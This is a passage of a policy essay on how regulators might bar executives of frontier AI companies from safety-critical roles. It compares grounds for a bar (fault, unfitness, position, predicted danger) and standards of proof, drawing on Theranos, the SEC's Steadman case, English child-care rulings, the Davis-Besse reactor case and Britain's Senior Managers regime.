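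Theranos appealed, and closed its laboratories later that year. It settled with CMS in April 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that CMS withdrew the revocation and cut the fine to $30,000, and that Theranos and Holmes each agreed to stay out of blood testing for at least two years. This undertaking replaced the ban on Holmes, who by then had no laboratory to run.

The SEC sued Holmes, Balwani and Theranos in March 2018, alleging that they had raised more than $700 million from investors by fraud. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. She paid $500,000, gave up voting control of the company and accepted a ten-year bar from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Theranos was private, so the bar did not require her to leave. She remained chief executive until June, when federal prosecutors announced criminal charges.

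A jury convicted her in January 2022 of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. The jury acquitted her of every charge it considered about defrauding patients. If the law had required a conviction before barring anyone over the danger to patients, regulators would have had to wait almost six years after the March 2016 letter, and would then have had no basis for a bar.

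The laboratory regulator could ban Holmes quickly because it could rely on her position as the ground for the ban. But this also limited the ban to laboratories, so she was free to run the rest of the company and raise money for it. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it barred a chief executive from "operating" models but let her keep setting the budget and deadlines of the people who operated them.

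### Excluding the managers of a sanctioned company

The US Department of Health and Human Services can also exclude people from federal health programmes such as Medicare. Those programmes will not pay for anything an excluded person provides, so a drug company would struggle to keep one as its chief executive. Under 42 U.S.C. 1320a-7(b)(15), the department can exclude people connected with a company that has been convicted of certain offences or excluded itself. It can exclude an officer or managing employee because of their position alone, but an owner only if she knew, or should have known, of the misconduct.

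In 2010 a subsidiary of Forest Laboratories, a drug maker, agreed to plead guilty to crimes that included obstructing an inspection and distributing an unapproved thyroid drug. The company agreed to pay $313 million in total. In April 2011 the department notified Howard Solomon, Forest's long-serving chief executive, that it might exclude him. Prosecutors had not charged him. Forest protested that he had done nothing wrong, and in August the department dropped the case after reviewing its file and the material from his lawyers.

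On paper, the department did not need evidence that Solomon was at fault. But under its October 2010 guidance, it favoured excluding managers who knew or should have known of the misconduct, and for others it considered their role and how they had responded. The abandoned case suggests that an agency may hesitate to end a prominent person's career without evidence that she did something wrong, even when the law allows it to, though one case cannot show that the power is useless.

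### Predicted danger

Security vetting bars people from sensitive work because of what they might do. The U.S. Navy refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state, citing old convictions and a past drinking problem, and he lost his job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not second-guess the Navy's judgment. The Court described a clearance decision as a prediction and called making such decisions "an inexact science at best".

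Egan had convictions, but a person can fail vetting without any. The Court noted that someone might fail because of close relatives in a hostile country. The same reasoning, applied to model weights, could exclude a capable and honest researcher because a foreign government might threaten her parents. The danger is real, but exclusion is a heavy burden to put on someone because of her family. It makes more sense to limit her access to the weights than to bar her from AI work generally.

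David Althaus and Tobias Baumann made a broader proposal in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They worry about people with strong psychopathic, narcissistic, sadistic and Machiavellian (manipulative) traits gaining power, including over advanced AI. They want researchers to develop measures of these traits that are hard to fake, and institutions to use them to help keep malevolent people out of powerful positions. Ordinary questionnaires work poorly for this because a manipulative person can work out what the employer wants to hear.

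Even a good test would struggle because dangerous people are presumably rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 role-holders are unfit. A test catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else:

- Of the 10 unfit people, it flags 8 and misses 2.
- Of the 990 others, it flags about 50.

The test therefore flags about 58 people, of whom only 8 are unfit, so a flagged person has roughly a one in seven chance of being unfit (8 divided by 57.5, or 14 per cent). If the regulator barred all 58, it would exclude about six suitable people for each unfit one. To give a flagged person an even chance of being suitable, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a hundred suitable people.

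The result depends heavily on how common unfitness is. If 100 of the 1,000 were unfit, the same test would flag 80 of them and 45 others, so most flagged people would be unfit. Someone who thinks ruthless people are unusually good at reaching the top will find screening more attractive. But nobody has a large group of confirmed malevolent AI executives on whom to measure the base rate or the test's accuracy.

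Supporters of screening reasonably reply that a flag can prompt a closer look without deciding the case. If investigators examined all 58 people using an equally accurate, independent second method, about 6 unfit people and 2 or 3 suitable ones would still be flagged, which is a far better result. But the process would miss nearly 4 of the original 10 unfit people. Independence is also a strong assumption, since someone charming enough to beat a personality test may charm an interviewer too.

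Investigators taking the closer look would ask whether the person had lied to colleagues, punished people who raised concerns or hidden test results. If they found such conduct, they could bar her for fault or unfitness without relying on her test score. If they found none, the score alone would be weak support for ending her career.

### Choosing a ground for AI

The table compares the grounds as they might apply to frontier AI.

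| Ground | Ease of proof | Main unfairness | Likely effect on executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Hardest, because the regulator must show what she knew or intended | Junior people who left written traces may be easier to catch than their bosses | They avoid misconduct, but may also avoid learning about problems |
| Unfitness | Moderate, because a pattern of poor work can be enough | She may not know in advance what counts as unfit | They keep better records and take training seriously |
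| Position | Easiest, once the case against the company succeeds | She may have done everything right | They watch their staff closely, but may hide failures or refuse risky jobs |
| Predicted danger | Easy to produce a score or a suspicion, hard to show that it is correct | She may never do any harm | They conceal debts, illnesses or family ties |

A chief executive who can lose her post only for knowing about a danger has a reason to avoid seeing safety reports. The banking law partly addresses this by covering continuing disregard. A bar for unfitness addresses it better, because a person whose job is to read warnings cannot defend herself by showing that she never read them.

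A bar based on position handles this problem best, because ignorance is no defence. But it also gives everyone in charge a shared interest in hiding the failure from the regulator. This is a serious drawback, because AI regulators would depend heavily on developers to report incidents. A statute could reduce it by exempting executives who promptly report a failure and fix it.

Unfitness, defined separately for each role, looks like the best main ground for most safety-critical roles. It lets the regulator bar a head of releases before she repeats a mistake, and consider whether she was careless or had 40 reports to read on the day she made it. Position could be a reason to open a case against the people in charge after a disaster, and each of them could then show that she had acted properly. A bar based on prediction, without any misconduct, is easiest to defend for access to model weights,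 where a single betrayal could be irreversible and the company can give the person other work.

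## How much proof a bar needs

A regulator that wants to bar the head of releases for unfitness first has to establish what she did. Suppose she says she read the evaluation before approving the launch. The company's logs have no record of anyone opening the file, but the logging system failed twice that week. The regulator may never be certain, so the law has to specify how sure the regulator must be to bar her.

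Lawyers call this level of certainty the standard of proof. They commonly distinguish four standards, and each is used in at least one system for removing people from their roles.

| Standard | What the decision-maker must believe | Example of removal from a role |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | There are specific reasons to think the allegation may be true | American regulators can suspend a banker whom prosecutors have charged with a serious crime of dishonesty, before any trial |
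| Balance of probabilities | The allegation is more likely true than false | The SEC bars people from the investment industry on this standard |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The allegation is highly probable | Some American states require it before a board revokes a doctor's licence |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | The tribunal that disciplines solicitors in England and Wales required it until 2019 |

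The banking example fits only approximately, because an American criminal charge often rests on "probable cause", a standard close to reasonable suspicion. Only the balance of probabilities has an agreed number, anything above 50 per cent. Judges generally avoid putting percentages on the other standards, but a rough guess is 75 per cent for clear and convincing evidence and at least 90 per cent for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

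### A permanent bar on the balance of probabilities

In June 1971 the SEC began disciplinary proceedings against Steadman, who managed several mutual funds. It found that he had broken rules on fraud, reporting and conflicts of interest over more than six years, and permanently barred him from working with investment advisers or registered investment companies. The SEC decided the facts on the balance of probabilities (in American law, a "preponderance of the evidence").

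Steadman argued that the SEC needed clear and convincing evidence because the possible sanctions were severe and the agency might prove intent to defraud from circumstantial evidence alone. He had some support from a 1977 ruling in which a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider another case under a higher standard. The court's opinion, reproduced by Justia, relied on the type of proof in fraud cases and the "extremely serious consequences" for the people accused.

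In *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981), the US Supreme Court rejected Steadman's argument by seven votes to two. The majority held that Congress had already chosen the preponderance standard in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs formal hearings at federal agencies. It did not decide that this standard was the fairest. The SEC had also used the standard since at least 1938. Steadman did not claim that the Constitution required a higher one, so the justices did not rule on that.

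If Congress created a bar for AI executives that required a formal hearing but set no standard of proof, the preponderance standard would therefore probably apply. New York's bill A3356 specifies that standard. Congress could also choose a higher one, and Justice Lewis Powell's dissent in *Steadman* gives a reason to do so. He pointed out that a criminal court can impose fines and probation only after proof beyond reasonable doubt, even though they are often much milder than permanent exclusion from a profession.

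Powell's comparison is more persuasive if a bar is meant to punish than if it is meant to protect people. If a court wrongly refuses to fine someone, a guilty person keeps some money, but if a regulator wrongly refuses to bar a dishonest fund manager, he goes back to managing other people's savings.

Some states have nevertheless given doctors the protection that Steadman wanted. Washington's highest court held in 2001 that due process requires clear and convincing evidence before the state revokes a medical licence, and California's courts also require it. This did not conflict with *Steadman*, where nobody had raised the constitutional question. The higher standard leaves patients less protected, because a medical board that thought it 65 per cent likely that a surgeon had operated while drunk could not revoke her licence on that ground.

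### What an appeal court checks

American courts that review an agency's decision often ask whether "substantial evidence" supports it. The phrase describes how far the judges will go in checking the agency's work, though it is easily mistaken for a rather weak standard of proof. The US Supreme Court explained in *Steadman* that a reviewing court asks only whether a reasonable person could have accepted the evidence as enough, and does not weigh it again.

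The 1946 Act also uses the words "substantial evidence" in its rules for the agency's own hearing, where the justices read them as requiring a preponderance. The two meanings have very different consequences for the person facing a bar. Suppose an AI agency bars the head of releases because it thinks it 55 per cent likely that she never opened the evaluation. The judges on appeal would have put the likelihood at 45 per cent, so they think she probably did open it. They should still uphold the finding if a reasonable person could have agreed with the agency.

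An appeal on these terms can still succeed when a necessary fact has almost no support. Gary Kornman, whom the SEC had permanently barred from the securities industry, tried this before a US Court of Appeals (2010), claiming that the record lacked substantial evidence that he had been an investment adviser at the relevant time. But the first hearing has to provide the main protection against ordinary factual mistakes.

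### Past facts, future risk and the response

A regulator deciding whether to bar someone has to answer three questions. Did the person do what the regulator alleges? Does that conduct show that she is likely to cause harm in future? Is a bar the right response? The standard of proof applies most naturally to the first question, but people often use it loosely for all three.

English child-protection law separates proof of past events from the risk of future harm with unusual care. A court can place a child in the care of a local authority if she is "likely to suffer significant harm", and a mistake in either direction can be terrible, as with an AI bar. In the House of Lords case *In re H. (Minors)* (1996), a 15-year-old girl had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse, and the council applied to take her three younger sisters into care. Before that case was heard, a criminal jury took 14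 minutes to acquit the stepfather. The judge in the care case still thought there was a "real possibility" that the girl was telling the truth, but he did not find the abuse proved. The council had no other basis for saying that the sisters were in danger, and the Lords ruled against it by three votes to two.

The UK Supreme Court's *Re S-B (Children)* (2009) set out the resulting rules. The court must find on the balance of probabilities that the past events happened. The future harm must be a real possibility but need not be more likely than not, and the likelihood required falls as the feared harm gets worse. The judges gave the example that a lower probability would justify immediate action if a child might be killed than if a child might not be sent to school. If these requirements are met, the court then decides which order, if any, would be best for the child.

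Under these rules, an AI regulator would have to show that the head of releases probably approved the launch without reading the evaluation. It would then ask how likely she was to do something similar again. A 20 per cent chance might be enough to justify a bar if her company's models could help someone build a weapon, but far too low if the worst outcome was a chatbot being rude to users. Even with a serious risk of repetition, a bar might be unnecessary if a second person could check her approvals.

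*Steadman* shows that a court can question a sanction even when it accepts the facts behind it. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, a federal appeals court accepted preponderance of the evidence as the standard for proving Steadman's violations. But it sent the case back to the SEC to explain the sanctions more fully, including why milder ones would not be enough.

### Whether graver allegations need stronger proof

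Some English judges used to think that the civil standard of proof rose with the seriousness of the allegation. They based this on a passage in *In re H*, which the case digest *Evidence allowed* quotes. Lord Nicholls said there that fraud is usually less likely than negligence, so a court will need stronger evidence to find fraud, but that the standard itself stays the same. Many courts missed this last point, and some suggested that the difference between the civil and criminal standards was largely illusory.

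The House of Lords ended the confusion over the civil standard of proof with its 2008 decision in *In re B (Children)*. A judge could not decide whether a 16-year-old girl was telling the truth when she accused her stepfather of abuse. Lord Hoffmann said there is "only one civil standard of proof", which is that the event more probably happened than not. Baroness Hale agreed that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of the consequences changes that standard.

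Hoffmann also explained why a serious allegation is not always improbable. If one of two people certainly assaulted a child, it makes no sense to start by assuming that neither did because such assaults are rare. The same is true of a faked safety test. Most engineers do not invent results, but if investigators have shown that the test never ran and only two people could have entered the figures, the honesty of most engineers is little reason to think that neither of them did it.

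Judges applying the civil standard can still examine the evidence closely. On the same day as *In re B*, the Lords decided a case about the release of a prisoner. According to LCCSA's *In the Matter of D (2008)*, a short summary of that case by a London solicitors' association, the standard is "finite and unvarying", although some cases call for a more critical or anxious look at the facts. An AI tribunal could therefore examine a career-ending allegation with great care and still uphold it if it was 51 per cent likely to be true.

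*In re B* would also stop a government from lowering the standard of proof because AI is dangerous. The seriousness of the consequences does not change the standard, whether the change would favor the regulator or the executive. A legislature could write a different rule, but it would have to do so openly.

### Lowering the standard for doctors and solicitors

In 2008, the British panels that discipline doctors moved from the criminal standard of proof (beyond reasonable doubt) to the civil standard (the balance of probabilities). The solicitors' tribunal did the same in 2019. These changes seem to offer a natural test of how much the standard matters, since the rule changed while the professions stayed the same.

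Counting the people each tribunal removed would not be enough to show the effect of lowering the standard of proof. Once the standard falls, a regulator may bring weaker cases that it would previously have dropped, so the proportion it wins might hardly change. Some of the accused may also settle earlier because they expect to lose. Caseloads change for other reasons too, including new kinds of complaint and larger investigation budgets.

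An invented example shows what a good study would have to measure. Suppose that in 15 of 100 similar cases, the evidence meets the civil standard but not the criminal one. Using the civil standard instead of the criminal one then adds 15 findings against people. If the allegations in those cases are on average 70 per cent likely to be true, 10 or 11 of the new findings will be correct and 4 or 5 will be wrong. The change is worthwhile unless a wrong finding does more than about 2.3 times as much damage as failing to make a correct one.

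A rise in the number of professionals losing their licences would be equally consistent with better protection of the public and with more injustice, so researchers would need to compare cases of similar strength before and after the change. They would also need to look for later evidence of mistakes, such as successful appeals by people the tribunal removed and further misconduct by people it cleared.

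### Deriving a threshold

The ratio of 2.3 comes from comparing the harms of the two possible mistakes, and the same comparison can set a threshold for any bar. Let *p* be the probability that a person is unfit for her role. Let *H* be the harm that barring her would prevent if she is unfit, and *C* the harm it would cause if she is fit, measured in the same units.

Barring her has an expected benefit of *pH*, because there is a probability *p* that the bar prevents the harm. It has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because with the remaining probability she is fit and the bar is a mistake. The bar is worth imposing when the benefit is larger:

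*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, and therefore:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

- If *H* equals *C*, the threshold is 1/2, or 0.5. The two mistakes are equally bad, so the regulator should go with whichever is more likely. This matches the balance of probabilities.
- If *H* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.1. A regulator should bar someone who is probably fit, because leaving an unfit person in the role would be so much worse.
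- If *C* is nine times *H*, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. This is roughly the territory of the criminal standard.

The formula also shows what values a standard of proof implies. If clear and convincing evidence means about 75 per cent certainty, a state that requires it to bar surgeons is acting as if wrongly ending a career were three times as bad as leaving an unfit surgeon at work, and patients might reasonably disagree.

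The match with legal standards is inexact, because *p* is the probability that someone is unfit, whereas a standard of proof usually applies to what the person did. A regulator might be 95 per cent sure that the head of releases skipped an evaluation but only 30 per cent sure that she is unfit, because it was her first lapse and she seems horrified by it.

### Catastrophic risk and weak evidence

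Many people who worry about AI think a bad enough accident could kill millions. If so, *H* looks enormous, and the threshold falls towards zero as *H* grows. If *H* were a million times *C*, a regulator should bar anyone with more than about a one in a million chance of being unfit, and an anonymous email would easily be enough evidence to meet that threshold.

The regulator would not need the email, because everyone in a safety-critical role, and every possible replacement, surely has more than a one in a million chance of being unfit. Taken literally, the argument would bar everyone from these roles. A regulator could not use it to choose who should run frontier AI development, though it might be an argument for stopping that development.

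A bar prevents only the extra risk that comes from having this particular person in the role, so it is a mistake to treat *H* as the whole cost of the disaster. Suppose a disaster would be a million times as costly as a mistaken bar. An unfit head of releases adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of it, and barring her removes half of that added risk, because the company that promoted her may replace her with someone similar. *H* is then only 50 times *C*, and the threshold is about 2 per cent. If she adds a 1 in 1,000,000 chance instead, *H* is half of *C* and the threshold rises to 67 per cent. Two sensible regulators could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about a risk this hard to measure, and one would then bar people on very weak evidence while the other demanded more than the ordinary civil standard.

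A mistaken bar can also make a disaster more likely. If the regulator removes a careful safety officer, her replacement may be less careful. Suppose that losing a good officer adds half as much risk as removing a bad one takes away, and that the damage to anyone's career is small by comparison. *C* is then half of *H*, and the threshold is one in three however many people the disaster might kill. This seems to me the most important correction to the argument, because it holds even if the danger is as large as claimed.

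Accusers would also respond to a low threshold, by accusing more people who are fit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 role-holders are unfit, and colleagues accuse half of the unfit people and 5 per cent of the others. An accused person then has about a 9 per cent chance of being unfit. If *H* is 19 times *C*, the threshold is 5 per cent, so barring everyone accused would make sense. But under that policy an ambitious deputy could get her boss's job by writing a letter, and a chief executive could silence a safety officer who keeps asking for delays. If the share of fit people accused then rises to 20 per cent, an accused person's chance of being unfit falls to about 2.5 per cent, which is below the threshold.

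The formula also compares a bar with doing nothing, which is rarely the only alternative. Suppose *H* is nine times *C*, but requiring a second signature on every release would prevent 90 per cent of the harm with almost no drawbacks. The bar could then prevent only the remaining 10 per cent of the harm, so the threshold rises from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent.

Temporary measures can be justified on much less evidence than a lasting bar. If a five-year bar would do 60 units of harm to a fit executive and prevent 60 units if she were unfit, it is justified only when the probability that she is unfit is above 50 per cent. Keeping her away from release decisions for one month, on full pay and without publicity, might do 0.1 units of harm if she is fit and prevent 1 unit if she is unfit, which lowers the threshold to about 9 per cent. Investigators can use the month to find out whether she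 read the evaluation.

### Acting on unproved reports

The best legal argument for acting on weak evidence comes from Lord Browne-Wilkinson's dissent in *In re H*. He imagined officials in 1940 who had received five unconfirmed sightings of aircraft that might be enemy bombers. They could not show that any one sighting was probably genuine, but they could reasonably conclude that a raid was a real possibility and sound the warning. On this view, a court assessing future danger should be able to rely on facts that suggest abuse without first finding that the abuse occurred.

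He was too cautious in thinking that the officials could not logically combine five unproved sightings into a finding that bombers were coming. If each sighting had a 20 per cent chance of being genuine and all five were independent, the chance that at least one was genuine would be about 67 per cent. Reports from five engineers who separately noticed signs that a manager had skipped an evaluation could likewise add up to proof on the balance of probabilities. But if all five had heard the story from the same colleague, the regulator would in effect have only one report.

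In *In re B*, the House of Lords unanimously reaffirmed the majority's approach in *In re H*. Lord Hoffmann accepted that reasoning like the air-raid officials' might be "prudent and appropriate" for some predictions (reproduced in Stop Injustice Now, 2008), but he thought Parliament had not allowed it for care orders. A legislature writing an AI law could allow such reasoning.

Barring someone on an unproved possibility would need a good reason, because a mistaken bar can end a career, while a false air-raid warning only sends a town to the shelters for a few hours. Baroness Hale also warned in *In re B (Children)* that if an unproved possibility were enough, the accused person would have to prove that she had not done it. An AI executive might find this impossible if her company had deleted the records.

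The UK Supreme Court went further in *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013), saying that "prediction is only possible where the past facts are proved". This is wrong as a claim about probability, as the air-raid example shows, but sensible as a limit on what the state may do to someone for years. The court accepted that reasonable suspicion can justify an investigation and even interim protection, but not long-term intervention.

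An AI regulator under these rules could remove the head of releases from launches while it investigated. If it ended up only 45 per cent sure that she had skipped the evaluation, it would have to let her return. It could still require a second signature on every dangerous release at every frontier developer, because a general rule does not depend on a finding against her.

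## Proving one person's part in a company's failure

A regulator can be certain that a company misled it and still be unable to bar anyone. In the earlier example of the faked safety test, only two engineers could have entered the figures. If no other evidence points to either of them, each is 50 per cent likely to have done it. The civil standard, the balance of probabilities, requires more than 50 per cent, so the regulator can bar neither. If four people could have entered the figures, each is only 25 per cent likely to have done it, and the regulator cannot meet the civil standard, let alone the criminal one.

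Attribution means connecting an organisation's failure to what a particular person did and knew. It is often harder than in this example, because one employee knows the facts, another writes the document, and a manager signs it without checking either.

### The cavity at Davis-Besse

The water in the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the reactor head (the lid of the steel vessel) so that operators can lower control rods into the core.

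In 2001 a similar plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in its nozzles. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, asked plants at high risk to describe their recent inspections and wanted new inspections by the end of the year. The company running Davis-Besse preferred to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for April 2002. It sent the NRC a series of letters about its past inspections, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February.

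During that shutdown, workers found a football-sized cavity in the reactor head by chance, when a cracked nozzle moved. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick.

The company had claimed that its inspections were far better than they were. Its figures and those of an expert who examined the inspection videos for the prosecution both appear in a federal appeals court's opinion attached to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff’s Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen’s Notice* (2010).

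| Inspection | Nozzles the company claimed to have viewed | Nozzles the expert could see | Nozzles he could see well enough for a proper examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

The last column is a little unfair to the company, which said only that it had "viewed" the nozzles. But its claims for all three inspections were too high even by the more generous count.

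Several people shaped these claims. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of the 2000 inspection, wrote in an early draft that the plant had inspected 95 per cent of the nozzles. Prasoon Goyal, another engineer, questioned this because acid deposits had blocked so much of the view. Siemaszko changed the figure to a "majority". When the contractor putting the letter together asked what that meant, Siemaszko answered 90 per cent. Goyal raised concerns again. The final letter still gave the impression of a thorough inspection, and Goyal signed the internal approval sheet despite his discomfort.

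FirstEnergy later agreed to pay $28 million in a deal that let it avoid prosecution, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006). Investigators could show that the company's letters were false by comparing them with the videos, but to bar an individual, they had to show that the person had known the letters were false.

### What Geisen knew

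In January 2006 the NRC barred David Geisen, the plant's former design engineering manager, from the nuclear industry for five years under its deliberate misconduct rule (10 CFR 50.5). The rule covers people who knowingly cause a licensed company to break the NRC's requirements or who deliberately give the NRC false information on something important.

The NRC had adopted the rule in 1991 because it worried that a worker dismissed for wilful misconduct could quietly find a job at another plant. The rule's first draft also covered "careless disregard" of the rules, according to the NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014), but the version the NRC applied to Geisen required actual knowledge.

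Geisen accepted that he had given the NRC false statements but denied knowing at the time that they were false. Almost every piece of evidence against him had an innocent explanation:

- **The restart in 2000.** Siemaszko had put a hold on the reactor because of the deposits. Geisen lifted it, stating that the head would be clean before the reactor restarted. This shows that he knew about the deposits, but he might have believed that the cleaning had worked.
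- **The emails.** Goyal had sent or copied him many messages about past inspections and the need for better access to the head. An email proves that someone sent it, and only weakly that the recipient read it and remembered it a year later.
- **The photographs.** Geisen wrote captions describing a set of inspection photographs as "representative", though the videos showed much larger deposits. He said that he had asked Siemaszko for representative pictures and had relied on earlier conversations with him.
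- **The meeting in November 2001.** Geisen showed the NRC parts of the inspection videos. An NRC official testified that he skipped the worst sections of the 1996 tape, but had "no idea" whether he did so on purpose. The same official remembered Geisen warning him that the 2000 tape was worse, which is an odd thing to volunteer if he wanted to hide the problem, although he then did not play it.
- **The motive.** Managers were under heavy pressure to keep the plant running. That was true of his colleagues too.

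The most direct evidence came from John Martin, a former NRC investigator who had interviewed Geisen in 2002. Working from handwritten notes, Martin testified that Geisen had admitted watching the videos in August 2001, before he wrote the captions. Geisen testified that he had not. If Martin's account was right, Geisen had seen the deposits for himself and his claim to have relied on Siemaszko was much less believable.

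### Why the jury and the tribunal differed

Federal prosecutors charged Geisen over largely the same statements. In October 2007 a jury convicted him on three of five counts, after three days of deliberation and an instruction from the judge to keep trying to agree. The judge, who called it a close case, sentenced him to three years of probation, fined him $7,500, and banned him from nuclear work for that period.

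In August 2009 a three-member NRC board voted two to one to set aside the five-year order. The board cleared him even though it needed only to find his guilt more likely than not, and a jury had already found him guilty beyond reasonable doubt.

The judge had allowed the jury to convict Geisen if he knew that the statements were false or if he was deliberately ignorant, meaning that he was aware of a high probability that they were false and avoided finding out. The jury did not have to say which. American courts can stop a convicted person from disputing facts in a later civil case, but only facts that the conviction required. Since the jury might have convicted Geisen for deliberate ignorance, which the NRC's rule did not cover, the board could decide for itself what he had known.

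This explains why the conviction did not bind the board, but the two-member majority's ruling also depended on finding the evidence of Geisen's knowledge too weak. The majority thought Martin credible but gave his record of the interview no weight. The board's decision on legal costs, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys’ Fees)* (2011), quotes the majority's reason, that the record was "irrefutably inconsistent" with other evidence of what Geisen was doing in August 2001. The dissenting member relied more on documents that Geisen admitted he had read, discussed or approved, and concluded that he had known.

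The verdict therefore doesn't show whether the jury agreed with the board about Geisen. They may have agreed, because the jurors could convict him without believing that he knew the truth if they thought he had suspected it and chosen not to look. Or the jurors may have believed Martin and disagreed with the board.

The two opposite results both stood on appeal because each reviewing body deferred to whoever had heard the witnesses. The appeals court upheld the conviction in July 2010, finding enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept either theory. Six weeks later the NRC's commissioners upheld the board's decision in his favour, although they had "no doubt" that the board could permissibly have decided that he knowingly misled the NRC.

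A recording of Martin's interview would have shown what Geisen said, but not whether his memory of August 2001 was accurate. A computer log of who had opened the videos, and when, would have been better evidence. AI companies often keep such logs for training data and test results. If a log shows that the head of releases had an evaluation open for nine seconds, that is strong evidence that she did not read it. If she had it open for two hours, the regulator would still have to find out what she understood.

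### Choosing not to know

In 2014 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed adding deliberate ignorance to its rule, so that regulators and prosecutors could apply the same test. The nuclear industry objected that the risks outweighed any benefit. The NRC dropped that part of the proposal (NRC, *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders*, 2015).

One reasonable argument for the industry's side is that deliberate ignorance is easy to confuse with carelessness, especially after an accident, when any unread email can look like a warning someone chose to ignore. The appeals court in Geisen's case accepted that judges should use the idea of deliberate ignorance sparingly for this reason. An engineer who fears losing her career over a missed message may also send every worry to twenty colleagues, which makes the important messages harder to find.

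A rule that requires actual knowledge rewards managers who avoid learning the facts, and at Davis-Besse people who had put their concerns in writing were still punished. Siemaszko had written in 2000 that the reactor head needed to be free of deposits for a proper inspection, and Goyal had objected to several drafts. The company fired both in September 2002 for their part in the misleading letters. Siemaszko later accepted a ban until April 2010, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case*. The NRC also sanctioned more senior people. EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry* reports that the agency issued five-year bans to three former employees, including Geisen.

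The "careless disregard" test from the NRC's first draft might have changed the outcome for Geisen. By his own account, he captioned safety photographs from memory, without watching all of the videos or checking the captions with the engineers who did the inspections. A regulator could have argued that this was reckless whether or not he knew the captions were false. He could still have replied that he reasonably trusted a colleague who knew more about the reactor head.

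### An Australian case built on inference

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and pension funds, had trouble at an earlier stage. In December 2018 it asked the Federal Court to disqualify five directors and executives of IOOF, a large wealth manager whose companies acted as trustees of pension funds. One of its main complaints was that those companies had used savers' own reserve funds to compensate them for losses. APRA argued that the companies had put IOOF's interests ahead of the savers'.

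Justice Jayne Jagot dismissed the whole case in *APRA v Kelaher* (2019). APRA had relied mainly on company records such as emails and minutes, and asked her to infer from them that the trustees had handled their conflicts of interest badly. She did not accept that the records proved the alleged breaches, which left APRA with little to attribute to the five individuals.

Minutes are weak evidence of how people reached a decision. If the minutes of a release meeting at an AI company say only "risks discussed, launch approved", the people there may have debated the risks carefully for an hour or not discussed them at all. A regulator would struggle to prove from such a record that nobody considered the risks, and a company that expects an investigation has little reason to write a fuller one. An AI law could require written reasons for every dangerous test or release. A missing record would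 then be a breach in itself, and the regulator would not need to work out what people had said.

### The letter about Jes Staley

Britain's FCA had much stronger documents against Jes Staley, who ran Barclays bank from 2015 to 2021. In 2019 it asked Barclays about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Barclays replied in a letter that the two men did not have a close relationship and had last been in contact well before Staley joined the bank. Other people drafted the letter, but Staley approved it.

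Emails from his earlier career at the American bank JPMorgan contradicted the letter. Staley had described Epstein as one of his "most cherished" friends. The two had also been in contact in the days before Barclays announced his appointment in October 2015. The FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and bar him from senior roles in finance because he lacked integrity, which is part of its fitness test.

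Staley challenged the decision and testified that he had not tried to mislead anyone. The tribunal also heard from Barclays' chairman about how the bank came to send the letter. In June 2025 the tribunal upheld the bar and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

Staley and Geisen had both approved misleading statements to a regulator, and both blamed a drafting process that involved other people. Geisen's statements were about the top of a reactor, which he could know about only through videos and colleagues, but Staley's were about his own friendship. Staley therefore could not plausibly claim that a junior colleague had misinformed him, and his emails were evidence of what he knew as well as of what was true.

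An AI regulator could use this difference when it designs the forms that executives sign. If the head of releases certifies that a model is safe and it later proves dangerous, she can say that her engineers told her it was safe. If she instead certifies that she read the full evaluation on Tuesday and asked for two failed tests to be repeated, she is describing her own conduct, so she will know whether the statement is true. Investigators can check it against the file log and the testing team's records.

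### Assigning responsibility in advance

British finance has gone further by trying to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to connect senior bankers to their banks' failures. By 2013 they had penalised only one former executive of HBOS, a bank that had needed rescuing. A parliamentary commission complained that bank leaders could escape responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to a collective decision.

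The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began to apply to banks in 2016 and later spread to most other financial companies. Regulators must approve people before they take the most senior roles. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and larger firms must also keep a map showing how these fit together. Under the certification part, employers must check at least once a year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their work.

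Under the duty of responsibility, a regulator can act against a senior manager if it proves four things:

- She was a senior manager at the time.
- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- She was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
- She did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

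The regulator does not have to prove that the manager knew about the breach. At Davis-Besse, it could have avoided the argument over Martin's notes by asking whether a reasonable engineering manager would have checked the photographs against the videos before sending them. In the example of the invented test results, it could ask whether the manager in charge of testing had any way to detect fake figures, even if it never discovered which engineer had entered them. A manager who had installed good controls but was still deceived by an engineer should keep her job.

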